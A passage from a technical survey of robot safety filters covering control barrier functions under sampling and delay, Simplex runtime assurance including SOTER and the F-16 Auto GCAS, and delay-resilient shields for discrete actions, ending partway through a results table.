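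This formula takes the same few operations every time, so its running time is easy to bound. Motor limits and further obstacles add linear conditions, and the filter then needs a numerical solver, whose iterations the designer has to cap. The optimization problem still has only as many unknowns as the machine has commands, and no false optima where a solver could get stuck. It also covers a single instant, whereas a planner has to search whole trajectories. Engineers use barrier functions elsewhere for the same reasons, for instance to keep a fast controller close to a slow plan, or to filter the output of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements.

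### Commands held between samples

The barrier theorem assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A digital controller instead measures the state, sends a command and holds it for T seconds until the next measurement. If the robot in front of the wall holds the permitted speed γh for T seconds, it travels γhT metres, and its clearance becomes

h − γhT = (1 − γT)h.

This is non-negative only if γT ≤ 1. With γ = 2 per second and T = 1 second, a robot one metre from the wall can drive towards it at 2 m/s and still satisfy the barrier condition when the filter checks it. The robot hits the wall half a second later, and the formula gives a clearance of −1 metre at the end of the second.

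A smaller γ fixes the rule for any known T. The robot can safely hold a closing speed of at most h/T, which is 1 m/s from a metre away if T is one second. If the robot held each command until the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe* answered, which takes a median of 38.6 seconds, the limit at that distance would be 2.6 cm/s. Because h/T approaches zero as T grows, the only safe command to hold when T has no bound is zero, or a retreat if there is room behind. The fast layer, not the planner, therefore has to set T, as with the response time in the following-distance formula.

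*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses a version of the condition that requires h at the next sample to be at least (1 − λ) times its current value, with λ between 0 and 1. In the wall example, λ is γT. Checking only at the samples is enough for the wall, because the clearance falls steadily during the hold. In other cases, h can drop below zero between samples and recover by the next one. For example, a small drone flying at 2 m/s covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Ignoring its size, it could be 5 centimetres in front of a 10-centimetre pole at one check and 5 centimetres behind it at the next, with a positive clearance both times.

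Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, close this gap with a buffer δ. If h can change by at most δ during a hold, and the filter ensures that h is at least δ at the end, then h is never negative during the hold. A sufficient δ is the steepest slope of h, times the greatest speed at which the state can change, times T. For the drone and the pole that is 20 centimetres, so a command that ends 5 centimetres behind the pole fails the test. The prediction also accounts for commands that affect the clearance only through acceleration, which the ordinary condition can miss. In a simulation on hilly ground, this filter kept a wheeled vehicle upright on a route where the unfiltered controller would have rolled it.

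Other simulations show that safety can depend on the update rate. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020), a simulated Segway had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. A filter that checked the condition only at the current state kept the Segway within this limit at 40 hertz but not at 20. A stricter filter, which accounted for sensor error and checked every state the Segway might reach before the next update, also kept it within the limit.

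The Hamilton–Jacobi switch has the same weakness, because it may act only after the machine can no longer be kept safe. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulated a robot car driving at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles, under a controller that ignored them. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions. Borquez then enlarged the unsafe region to include all states from which the car could enter it within one update period, under the worst command and disturbance. This raised the number of collision-free runs to between 67 and 86 of every 100.

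Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to the fallback, which was computed for continuous steering but also had to hold each command. Oddly, the enlarged region worked better with longer periods. Borquez suggests that the enlargement is designed for a controller that steers toward the obstacles, so it gives more protection than needed against one that ignores them. The grid may also have contributed, since its cells were 2 centimetres wide and the car moves only 3 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

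### Margins that grow with the hold time

A designer can also keep the barrier condition and tighten it by a margin ν that covers whatever may happen during the hold:

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν(T, x_k).

Here x_k is the measured state and u_k is the command that the controller will hold for the next T seconds. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several formulas for the margin. The simplest is ν = LΔT, where Δ is the greatest speed at which the state can change and L is the most that the two sides of the condition can shift per unit change in the state. An older formula, from work on robotic grasping, replaces T with (e^{KT} − 1)/K, where K is another constant of the machine, so the margin grows exponentially with T. A third uses the largest actual shift over the reachable states instead of multiplying the worst cases L and Δ.

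Their own best formula works with the curvature of h. Let η be an upper limit on how fast ḣ can fall during the hold, or zero if it cannot fall. After τ seconds, h is then at least h(x_k) + ḣτ − ½ητ². Suppose the filter enforces

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −(λ/T)h(x_k) + ½ηT, with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

Substituting this into the bound gives h ≥ (1 − λτ/T)h(x_k) + ½ητ(T − τ). Both terms are nonnegative for every τ between 0 and T, so the machine is safe throughout the hold. In the wall example, the speed is constant during the hold, so η is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier rule, u ≤ λh/T. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) applies a similar second-order expansion to systems whose commands act on h only through its higher derivatives.

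Each margin makes part of the safe set unusable, because the tightened condition stops the approach before h reaches zero. Breeden and colleagues call the largest h at which this happens the physical margin. It grows in proportion to T under the linear formula and to T² under the curvature formula, where it equals ηT²/(2λ) for the worst η. They computed the smallest achievable values for a robot that steers like a unicycle around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units:

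| Hold time (s) | Exponential formula | Linear formula | Curvature formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |

The margin grows with the square of the hold time, so long holds need much larger margins than short ones. Extending the last column gives a margin of 1.3 units for a one-second hold and 130 units, or 13 times the obstacle's radius, for a ten-second hold.

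Breeden and colleagues ran two simulations with a hold time of 0.1 seconds. Every margin except the exponential one had a global version, computed once for the whole safe set, and a local version, recomputed for the states within reach. In the first simulation, the unicycle robot had to drive around the obstacle to a target. It turned away from the target under the exponential margin and both linear ones, but reached it under the smaller margins. In the second, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument to a new direction without pointing it within 36 degrees of an object such as the Sun. It diverged from the target direction under all the global margins except the curvature one, and reached it under the other margins.

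The unicycle robot then had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. It got through with either curvature margin, but the other margins forced it to stop. Oversized margins thus hinder progress rather than reduce safety, and if a robot halts in front of a passable gap, its hold time may be too long.

The machine must also be strong enough to satisfy the tightened condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that it always can if some available command achieves ḣ ≥ −Γh + m in every safe state, and if the hold time T is at most λ/Γ and at most 2m/M. Here Γ and m are positive constants, and M is the largest η in the safe set. The constant m measures the machine's reserve capacity for moving away from danger. If M is positive, the reserve this guarantee requires grows in proportion to the hold time.

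Many engineers skip such calculations and sample fast, expecting any violation to be small. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) proves that, under smoothness conditions, fast enough sampling keeps the machine inside a slightly enlarged safe set. But in the paper's simulated cruise control, a car that started at the edge of the original set left it at every sampling frequency tested. Adding a push away from the edge to each command prevented this when hold times were short enough.

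Bahati and colleagues admit that the constants in the formula for the permitted hold time are hard to find in practice. They therefore also propose event-triggered updates, in which the controller holds a command until the barrier condition is about to fail, then computes a new one. This requires fewer updates while the car ahead is far away. However, a monitor must evaluate the condition continuously, and the new command must be ready as soon as the update is triggered, so a slow planner can't supply it.

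### Delays before a command takes effect

Commands may also take effect late because of computation, communication or slow motors. Molnar and colleagues put typical delays at milliseconds in robots and a few tenths of a second in automated vehicles. Under the simpler filter, a delay of 30 milliseconds was enough to take Singletary and colleagues' Segway out of its permitted range. During the delay, the machine carries out commands that the controller has already sent and cannot recall, so checking a condition at the current state does not establish that a new command will be safe when it takes effect.

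If the delay is known, the filter can predict the state at which a new command will act. Singletary and colleagues assume a delay of n control periods and store the last n commands. In each cycle, the filter uses a model of the machine to simulate these commands from the present state, then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. They prove that the machine stays safe if the model is accurate and the machine was safe during the first n periods, before any command could arrive. If the model has a small error with a known limit, the filter can check all states within that limit of the predicted state.

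Suppose the robot is one metre from the wall, approaching at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.4 seconds. It will travel 0.6 metres before a new command takes effect, so the filter applies the rule u ≤ 2h to the remaining clearance of 0.4 metres and limits the speed to 0.8 m/s. Without the prediction, it would have allowed 2 m/s. If the true delay is 0.6 seconds, the clearance will be only 0.1 metres when the command takes effect, and 0.8 m/s will be four times the permitted speed. If the delay is 0.7 seconds, the robot will hit the wall before the command takes effect.

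*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of a wrong delay estimate as a disturbance and tightens the barrier condition to withstand it, mostly near the edge of the safe set. The guarantee requires a known limit on that disturbance. In the wall example, a designer who knows only that the delay is at most 0.5 seconds can assume that the robot will travel 0.75 metres before the command acts. If the delay has no upper limit, the worst case for a robot moving towards the wall is always a collision. Prediction can therefore compensate for delays from motors, cables and the filter's own computation, which engineers can often bound, but not for a planner that may never respond.

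Other objects also move during the delay, and the filter has no record of their future commands. Molnar and colleagues include the position and speed of these objects in the barrier function and assume the worst error within stated limits. In one of their simulations, a Segway passes under a moving obstacle. It leans backwards to get underneath when there is no delay, but with a delay the predictive filter makes it approach, reverse to make room and then lean forward.

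### When the program has no solution

These methods all need a valid barrier function, which is hard to find. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing construction methods tend to work only for restricted classes of machines and to scale poorly. The Hamilton–Jacobi value function is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, but the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Molnar and colleagues add that even checking a proposed barrier function h is difficult when commands have limits, as motor and brake commands always do.

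The wheeled robot's rule, which allows a speed of up to twice the distance to the wall, would fail on the drone. At 5 metres the rule permits 10 m/s, although the drone needs 10 metres to stop from that speed. To keep obeying the rule, the drone would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times its maximum of 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. With γ = 0.5 per second, the drone needs its full braking at 10 m/s, and the rule is valid up to that speed. But the drone then has to stay 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, twice its stopping distance.

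Conditions that can be met one at a time can also contradict each other. A robot in a narrow corridor might have a person approaching from each end at 1 m/s, both 0.4 metres away. With γ = 2 per second, the robot has to retreat from each of them at 0.2 m/s or more, which it cannot do in both directions at once. Kiss and colleagues derive a formula that lets a designer test, before the machine is on the road, whether a limit on the state and a limit on the command are always compatible. They demonstrate it on a cruise control with delayed actuators.

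A filter must still send a command when its optimization program has no solution. Singletary and colleagues use a fallback for this case, and their safe set contains only states from which the fallback still works. Near the edge of this set, the tightened barrier condition may rule out every command, in which case the filter switches to the fallback.

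## Switching to a simpler, verified controller

Some safety filters pass the normal controller's commands through unchanged until the fallback controller might soon be unable to keep the machine safe, then give the fallback full control. This design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Aerospace engineers class it as a form of runtime assurance, their term for safety filters in general.

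A Simplex system has three parts. The high-performance controller may be a neural network, a program from another company or a human pilot, and it does not need to be verified. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and usually slower or more cautious. The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller runs the motors.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) see this design as a near-term way to certify complex controllers for uses such as civil aviation, where some failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. ASTM, a standards body, has published a Simplex-based standard for unmanned aircraft. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that even with this architecture, some confidence in the high-performance controller itself is still needed.

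### The recoverable region and the decision period

The recoverable region contains the states from which the backup, if it took over immediately, would keep the machine out of the failure set for ever. It is a safe set with the backup as its policy. A cautious backup makes the region smaller because it cannot recover from some states that a more skilful controller could.

The decision module can check whether the current state lies in a region computed in advance or, like the drone's monitor, simulate the backup from that state. Simulation works for more complex machines and adapts to changing surroundings, but prediction errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre. Some machines compute a new backup manoeuvre for each plan.

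The decision module must switch before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because it checks only once every decision period, Δ. The machine may come close to the edge just after a check, and up to Δ seconds may pass before the next one. If the backup also runs once every Δ seconds, up to Δ more may pass before its first command. In that case, the module must switch unless the machine is certain to stay in the recoverable region for the next 2Δ seconds, whatever the high-performance controller does.

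For the drone flying at a wall, the worst command is full acceleration towards the wall. Suppose the drone can accelerate as hard as it brakes, at a = 5 m/s². After 2Δ seconds its speed is v + 2aΔ, and it must still have room to stop. The smallest distance at which the high-performance controller may keep control is

s = 2vΔ + 2aΔ² + (v + 2aΔ)² / (2a).

This is the RSS formula for a stationary car in front, with a response time of 2Δ. At 10 m/s, the backup has to take over about 12 metres from the wall if Δ is 0.05 seconds, 35 metres if Δ is 0.5 seconds, and 70 metres if Δ is 1 second.

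### SOTER's conditions

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, turns this rule into a theorem. It calls the set that the machine must not leave φ_safe, and uses a smaller set inside it, φ_safer, to decide when the high-performance controller may return. A module is well-formed if it meets these conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often.
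- Both controllers send the same kinds of command.
- From any state in φ_safe, the backup keeps the machine in φ_safe for ever.
- From any state in φ_safe, the backup eventually brings the machine into φ_safer and keeps it there for at least Δ seconds.
- From any state in φ_safer, no sequence of commands can take the machine out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds.

While the high-performance controller is in charge, the decision module switches to the backup if any sequence of commands could take the machine out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds. While the backup is in charge, the module returns control as soon as the machine is in φ_safer.

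To see why this is safe, suppose the module switches to the backup at time T. At the previous check, at T − Δ, the module either found that no commands could take the machine out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds, or returned control from a state in φ_safer, where the last condition guarantees the same. Either way, the machine stays in φ_safe until T + Δ. The backup runs at least once before then, and the third condition keeps the machine in φ_safe from then on.

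That third condition makes φ_safe a recoverable region. Desai and colleagues describe φ_safe in their drone tests as the space without obstacles. That set is too large for a machine with momentum, so φ_safe has to limit speed as well as position.

The proof does not use the high-performance controller's period. The check covers every command the motors can carry out, including an old command held for the full 2Δ seconds, so it already allows for a late or crashed controller. The first condition limits this controller's period to Δ, but Desai and colleagues include that limit for smooth transitions. If a designer used the GPT-4o planner in *HiMe* directly as the high-performance controller, the limit would require a Δ longer than the planner's median latency of 38.6 seconds. The designer could instead satisfy the condition with a small program that repeats the planner's latest command every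 Δ seconds.

### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone, in a simplified setting without wind and with fixed obstacles at known positions. The drone's standard flight controller overshot at high speed and sometimes hit obstacles. It completed a short course in 10 seconds on average, while a verified backup needed 24. With SOTER switching between the two, the drone needed 14 seconds.

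A second module protected the battery. It triggered a landing if the greatest possible drain over the next 2Δ seconds might leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. Its Δ could be longer because a battery drains slowly. A third module checked the routes of a planner in which the experimenters had planted bugs.

The drone then flew 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours of simulation. The high-performance controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and the backups prevented a possible failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup in time. The programs ran on ordinary operating-system timers, and Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system could prevent these crashes.

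### Failures that the decision module cannot detect

The simulated crashes show that a correct decision to switch can still fail if the backup acts too late. On a shared processor, the high-performance controller could cause the same failure without sending a bad command, by using computing time that the backup needs. Running the backup on its own processor removes this particular conflict.

Another weakness is that the decision module and the two controllers depend on the same sensors and the same estimate of the drone's state, which SOTER assumes is accurate within known limits. If the program that computes the position freezes while the drone is in a safe spot, its last value stays in place. The decision module then treats the drone as hovering there and leaves the high-performance controller in charge, even if the drone has since moved into danger.

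Even when messages arrive on time, the decision module may read them late. SOTER's formal model leaves out message queues and lets every program read the latest value directly. Suppose instead that position messages enter a long queue every 10 milliseconds, and the decision module takes one message every 150 milliseconds. The module falls 14 messages further behind at each check. After ten seconds, it is checking a position more than nine seconds old, even though it has met every deadline.

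A queue that keeps only the newest message prevents this backlog, and timestamps let the module reject old data. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor that checks for stale sensor signals and components that have stopped sending regular "heartbeat" messages. The designer must decide what the machine does when the monitor detects a fault, since a backup that relies on the failed sensor can't be trusted either.

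### Returning control

A Simplex system may switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. This chattering wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. In their drone tests, Desai and colleagues chose the largest φ_safer that their conditions allow. Control then returns as soon as the reason for the switch is gone, and the proof allows another switch at the next check. With the 150-millisecond decision period in one of their code examples, the controllers could alternate more than six times a second.

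A planner that sends no new commands can cause a slower version of the same problem. If a program keeps repeating the command to fly towards the wall, the backup moves the drone away, the decision module returns control, and the drone flies at the wall again. The drone is safe but may make no progress until the planner sends a new command. The designer can break the loop by requiring a new command before the decision module returns control.

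The usual remedy for chattering is to make the condition for returning to the high-performance controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. Another is a dwell time, a minimum period for which a controller must stay active. Switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller alone keeps it stable, and a long enough dwell time prevents this. In a Simplex system, the dwell time may apply only to the backup, because forcing the high-performance controller to stay active could delay the switch to the backup when it is needed.

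*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a dwell time on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The high-performance controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which could drive the robot at up to 1 m/s. The backup controller steered towards a point on the path one metre ahead, at no more than 0.5 m/s.

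To estimate the recoverable region, they simulated the backup 1,190,700 times from different positions and angles. Within the region they accepted, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. They reduced this limit to 0.631 metres because the robot can travel 5 centimetres in one control period. This margin covers only one period of delay, so the backup has to act in the same cycle as the decision. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time.

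On a simulated track with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained network strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path without the backup and up to 0.94 metres with it. The fully trained network also broke the one-metre limit without the backup, straying 1.38 metres, but strayed only 0.71 metres with it. With the backup, the fully trained network's average speed fell from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s, almost exactly the speed of the backup alone. This is partly because the dwell time commits the robot to about 6 metres of slow driving after every switch, on a 70-metre track.

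The deviation of 0.94 metres met the requirement but exceeded the simulated worst case of 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues explain that their simulated paths had not included such sharp corners. The limit left enough margin for the larger deviation, but a narrower pavement might not have.

### Several backups

A single backup controller has to work in every situation, which limits the states from which the robot can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two backups. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The high-performance controller stays in control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted next state.

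They computed the recoverable regions in advance with methods that cover whole ranges of states and path curvatures instead of samples. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. During the drive, the decision module uses only the regions for the curvatures ahead. After a switch, it can change to the other backup only if that backup has a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so the backups cannot alternate endlessly. Control returns when the robot enters a small region around the path, without a fixed dwell time.

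In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, a fault reversed the high-performance controller's steering for three seconds. Looking ahead one 50-millisecond control period was enough to keep the robot within one metre of its path in all 4,000 runs. With both backups, the decision module could let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup alone.

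The physical robot needed a much longer look-ahead. These are its largest deviations on three circular tracks with injected faults:

| Look-ahead (s) | Slower backup (m) | Faster backup (m) | Both (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The proof's equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensated for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the necessary look-ahead time by experiment, so the proof does not cover it. With a look-ahead of half a second, each backup alone kept the robot within a metre. With the backups combined, the robot exceeded that limit three times, after the decision module had switched directly to the faster backup. Adding a backup can therefore make a machine less safe even if it enlarges the recoverable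 region in theory.

Over 81,749 decisions, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control period. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

Aircraft may need different backups for different dangers, such as the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two backups could then command conflicting manoeuvres. SOTER's theorem for combining modules does not cover this case, because it assumes that no two modules control the same output. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground. A system that considers all the dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

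### The aircraft ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used a Simplex system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the high-performance controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over if the path would come too close to the ground and returns control once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

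Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing input from the student, who was in effect a planner that had stopped responding.

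Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would accept a takeover in the last 1.5 seconds before the manoeuvre would be too late. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would descend more than 1,350 feet in that time. Delays and prediction errors have to fit within that margin.

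The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A conscious pilot can keep flying without the protection, but a robot with no pilot would need another fallback.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s,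 from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin helped develop the system. Their counts of rescues are good evidence that the backup works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number of crashes it did not prevent. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

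### Switching or gradual correction

At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the barrier filter described earlier would make the drone brake at 3 m/s² or more. A Simplex system with a decision period of 0.05 seconds would take over at about the same distance and brake at the full 5 m/s². The barrier filter is gentler and stays closer to the planner's command, but it needs a valid barrier function and usually a solver for its quadratic program, while the Simplex system needs only a backup controller and a test of whether the drone is in the recoverable region.

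Researchers disagree about which approach chatters more. Hobbs and colleagues write that gradual correction eliminates chattering because the filter's output changes smoothly. Jäger and colleagues object that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can repeatedly turn the filter's constraint on and off. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth with exact measurements may still produce jerky commands when its sensors are noisy. Jäger and colleagues also point out that the filter's optimisation problem becomes much harder when commands do not enter the equations of motion linearly, and that a maximum running time for the solver is then difficult to guarantee.

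Blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup as danger increases, also avoids an abrupt switch. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

Staying close to a slow planner's command becomes less useful as the command ages. A robot that has received nothing for a minute gains little from following the old command as closely as safety permits, and may do better to let the backup controller stop it. While the planner is responding normally, gradual correction disturbs the task less than switching to the backup. A designer can also combine gradual correction with switching, as Singletary and colleagues did in their Segway filter.

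## Shielding discrete decisions against delay

The filters described so far adjust or replace continuous commands such as speeds and accelerations. Many planners instead choose from a short list of actions, such as crossing a road or waiting. A shield is a safety filter for these choices. Engineers compute it in advance from a formal specification of what must never happen and a finite model of the world.

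### Computing the permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard construction, which begins with a specification in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For a delivery robot that has to cross a footpath, let r mean that the robot is in the crossing cell and p mean that a pedestrian is in it. The specification is then G ¬(r ∧ p). Temporal logic can also express rules about timing, such as that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Software translates the formula into an automaton, whose state records the part of the history that matters, such as how long the valve has been open.

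The designer also needs a finite model. Here the footpath is a row of cells and each step lasts half a second. In each step the pedestrian stays put or moves one cell in either direction. The robot waits beside the path. Once it starts to cross, it occupies the crossing cell for two steps and cannot stop or turn back. A model may be coarse, but it has to include everything the real pedestrian might do.

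The automaton and the model together define a two-player game. One player chooses the robot's actions and loses if the specification ever fails, while the other chooses the pedestrian's moves. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can keep the specification satisfied forever, whatever the pedestrian does. To find it, the software starts with all states that do not violate the specification. It then repeatedly removes any state from which every robot action could lead, after some pedestrian move, outside the set, until there are no more states to remove. This is the same backward calculation as for the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, except that each state gets a yes or no instead of a distance.

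In the crossing example, the software removes the state in which the robot has just entered the crossing cell and the pedestrian is one cell away, because the pedestrian could step into the cell while the robot is still there. The permitted actions in each state are those that keep the game in the winning region for every pedestrian move. The robot may always wait, but it may start only if the pedestrian is at least three cells away, because a pedestrian two cells away could reach the crossing during the robot's second step.

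### Menus and corrections

Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the result. A preemptive shield gives the planner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the planner choose any action, then replaces it if it is not permitted.

When the planner is slow, its menu of safe actions may be out of date by the time its choice arrives. Suppose the menu includes crossing because a pedestrian is four cells away. If the planner takes two steps to choose crossing, the pedestrian may by then be only two cells away. The shield must either limit the menu to actions that will still be safe after the planner's longest delay or check the choice again when it arrives. A correcting shield already checks each action on arrival, so its safety argument does not depend on the planner's latency.

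The robot in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has such an independent check. Its planner takes a median of 590 milliseconds to rank candidate actions, but a shield on the robot evaluates each one in 14 milliseconds, and only the shield's delay affects safety. Moving the planner to a nearby workstation reduced its median to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of its decisions then missed a 300-millisecond limit and triggered a fallback on the robot.

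The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that a shield that permits every action within the winning region interferes as little as any safe shield can, like the perfect filter described earlier. A least-interfering shield may not exist for a liveness requirement, such as "the robot must eventually cross". If the planner keeps waiting, the shield has to force the crossing at some step, which would also override a planner that was going to cross one step later.

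### Old observations

The shield's own observations may also be late. If they are k steps old, the shield has to allow for every state that the world may have reached since. In the crossing example, a pedestrian seen at distance D may now be up to k cells nearer, so the robot may start only if D is at least k + 3:

| Age of observation, k (steps) | Where a pedestrian seen at 6 cells may be now | Smallest observed distance for starting |
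|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 cells away | 3 cells |
| 2 | 4 to 8 cells away | 5 cells |
| 5 | 1 to 11 cells away | 8 cells |

A robot that sees a pedestrian six cells away is therefore allowed to start if the observation is two steps old, but not if it is five steps old. If the camera covers ten cells in each direction, an empty view means the nearest pedestrian was at least 11 cells away. With a delay of nine steps, or 4.5 seconds, the robot is not allowed to start even when the view is empty, so it never starts. If k has no limit, a pedestrian observed at any distance could have reached the crossing by now, so the robot must always wait.

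If observations are timestamped, the shield can use the age of the newest one in place of k and permit the crossing only when the observed distance is large enough. The safety argument then holds for any delay, provided the timestamps are correct and the robot can safely wait without observations. A long delay still prevents the robot from crossing.

Like the barrier filters that compensate for a known delay, the shield must remember its own recent commands, since the robot may have started to cross after the newest observation. Late actions cause the same difficulty as late observations, and *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) switches from one to the other without loss of generality. It reports that earlier work also covered out-of-order messages and a bounded number of lost messages.

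*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) studies which games the robot's side can win under every delay. A strategy that works for one delay also works for any shorter one. The paper proves that each safety game has a "decisive" delay, beyond which a longer delay doesn't change whether the robot's side can win. The decisive delay can be exponential in the size of the game. Deciding whether the robot's side wins under every delay is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time.

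With a delay of k steps, the shield must choose its first k actions before it has observed anything. To tolerate delays of any length, it therefore needs arbitrarily long sequences of actions that are safe without observations. Waiting beside the path is one example, but a robot that has to dodge moving people has no such sequence, so its shield needs a bound on how late observations can arrive.

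### Delay-resilient shields

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm by Chen and others to compute shields for a known worst-case delay. The algorithm solves the game first without delay, then with a delay of one step, two steps and so on. For each longer delay, it takes the last observed state and the commands already sent, and lists every observation that could arrive next. It permits an action only if the shield for the delay one step shorter would permit it after each of those observations.

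In the crossing example, the shield without delay permits starting when the pedestrian is at least three cells away. With one step of delay, a pedestrian seen at distance D may next appear at D − 1, so D must be at least four. Each further step of delay adds another cell, which gives the k + 3 in the table. The algorithm discards any state that is lost under a short delay, since it is lost under longer ones too. This saves a lot of computation in practice, although the worst case still grows exponentially with the delay.

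A correcting shield must also select a permitted action to replace a forbidden one. One criterion is the controllability value, the largest delay for which the shield can still keep a state safe. The thesis illustrates it with a robot on a grid of 7 by 9 cells with two forbidden cells. The robot and its surroundings take turns moving it by up to one cell, with the surroundings acting like gusts of wind. Four cells, two of them between a forbidden cell and the edge of the grid, are safe with a delay of two steps but not three, so their controllability value is 2. A delayed shield cannot observe the current state, so it picks the replacement with the highest average controllability value over all the states the world may have reached.

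A criterion that takes less computation is the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, which the 2023 paper calls robustness. In most states of its tests, both criteria led to the same replacement. But Cano Córdoba proves that they can differ by any amount, so distance from danger is an unreliable measure of how much delay a state can tolerate. If the surroundings behave entirely predictably, a state right next to danger can tolerate any delay. Other states are many steps from danger but unsafe under a short delay, because the right action depends on something the shield has not yet observed.

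The experimenters tested the shields in a grid world with four dead ends, where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The thesis adds results for menu shields. Each figure is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps, and the correcting shield is the one that maximises controllability:

| Delay (steps) | Treasures, menu | Treasures, correction | Interventions, menu | Interventions, correction |
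|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 117.4 | 85.0 |
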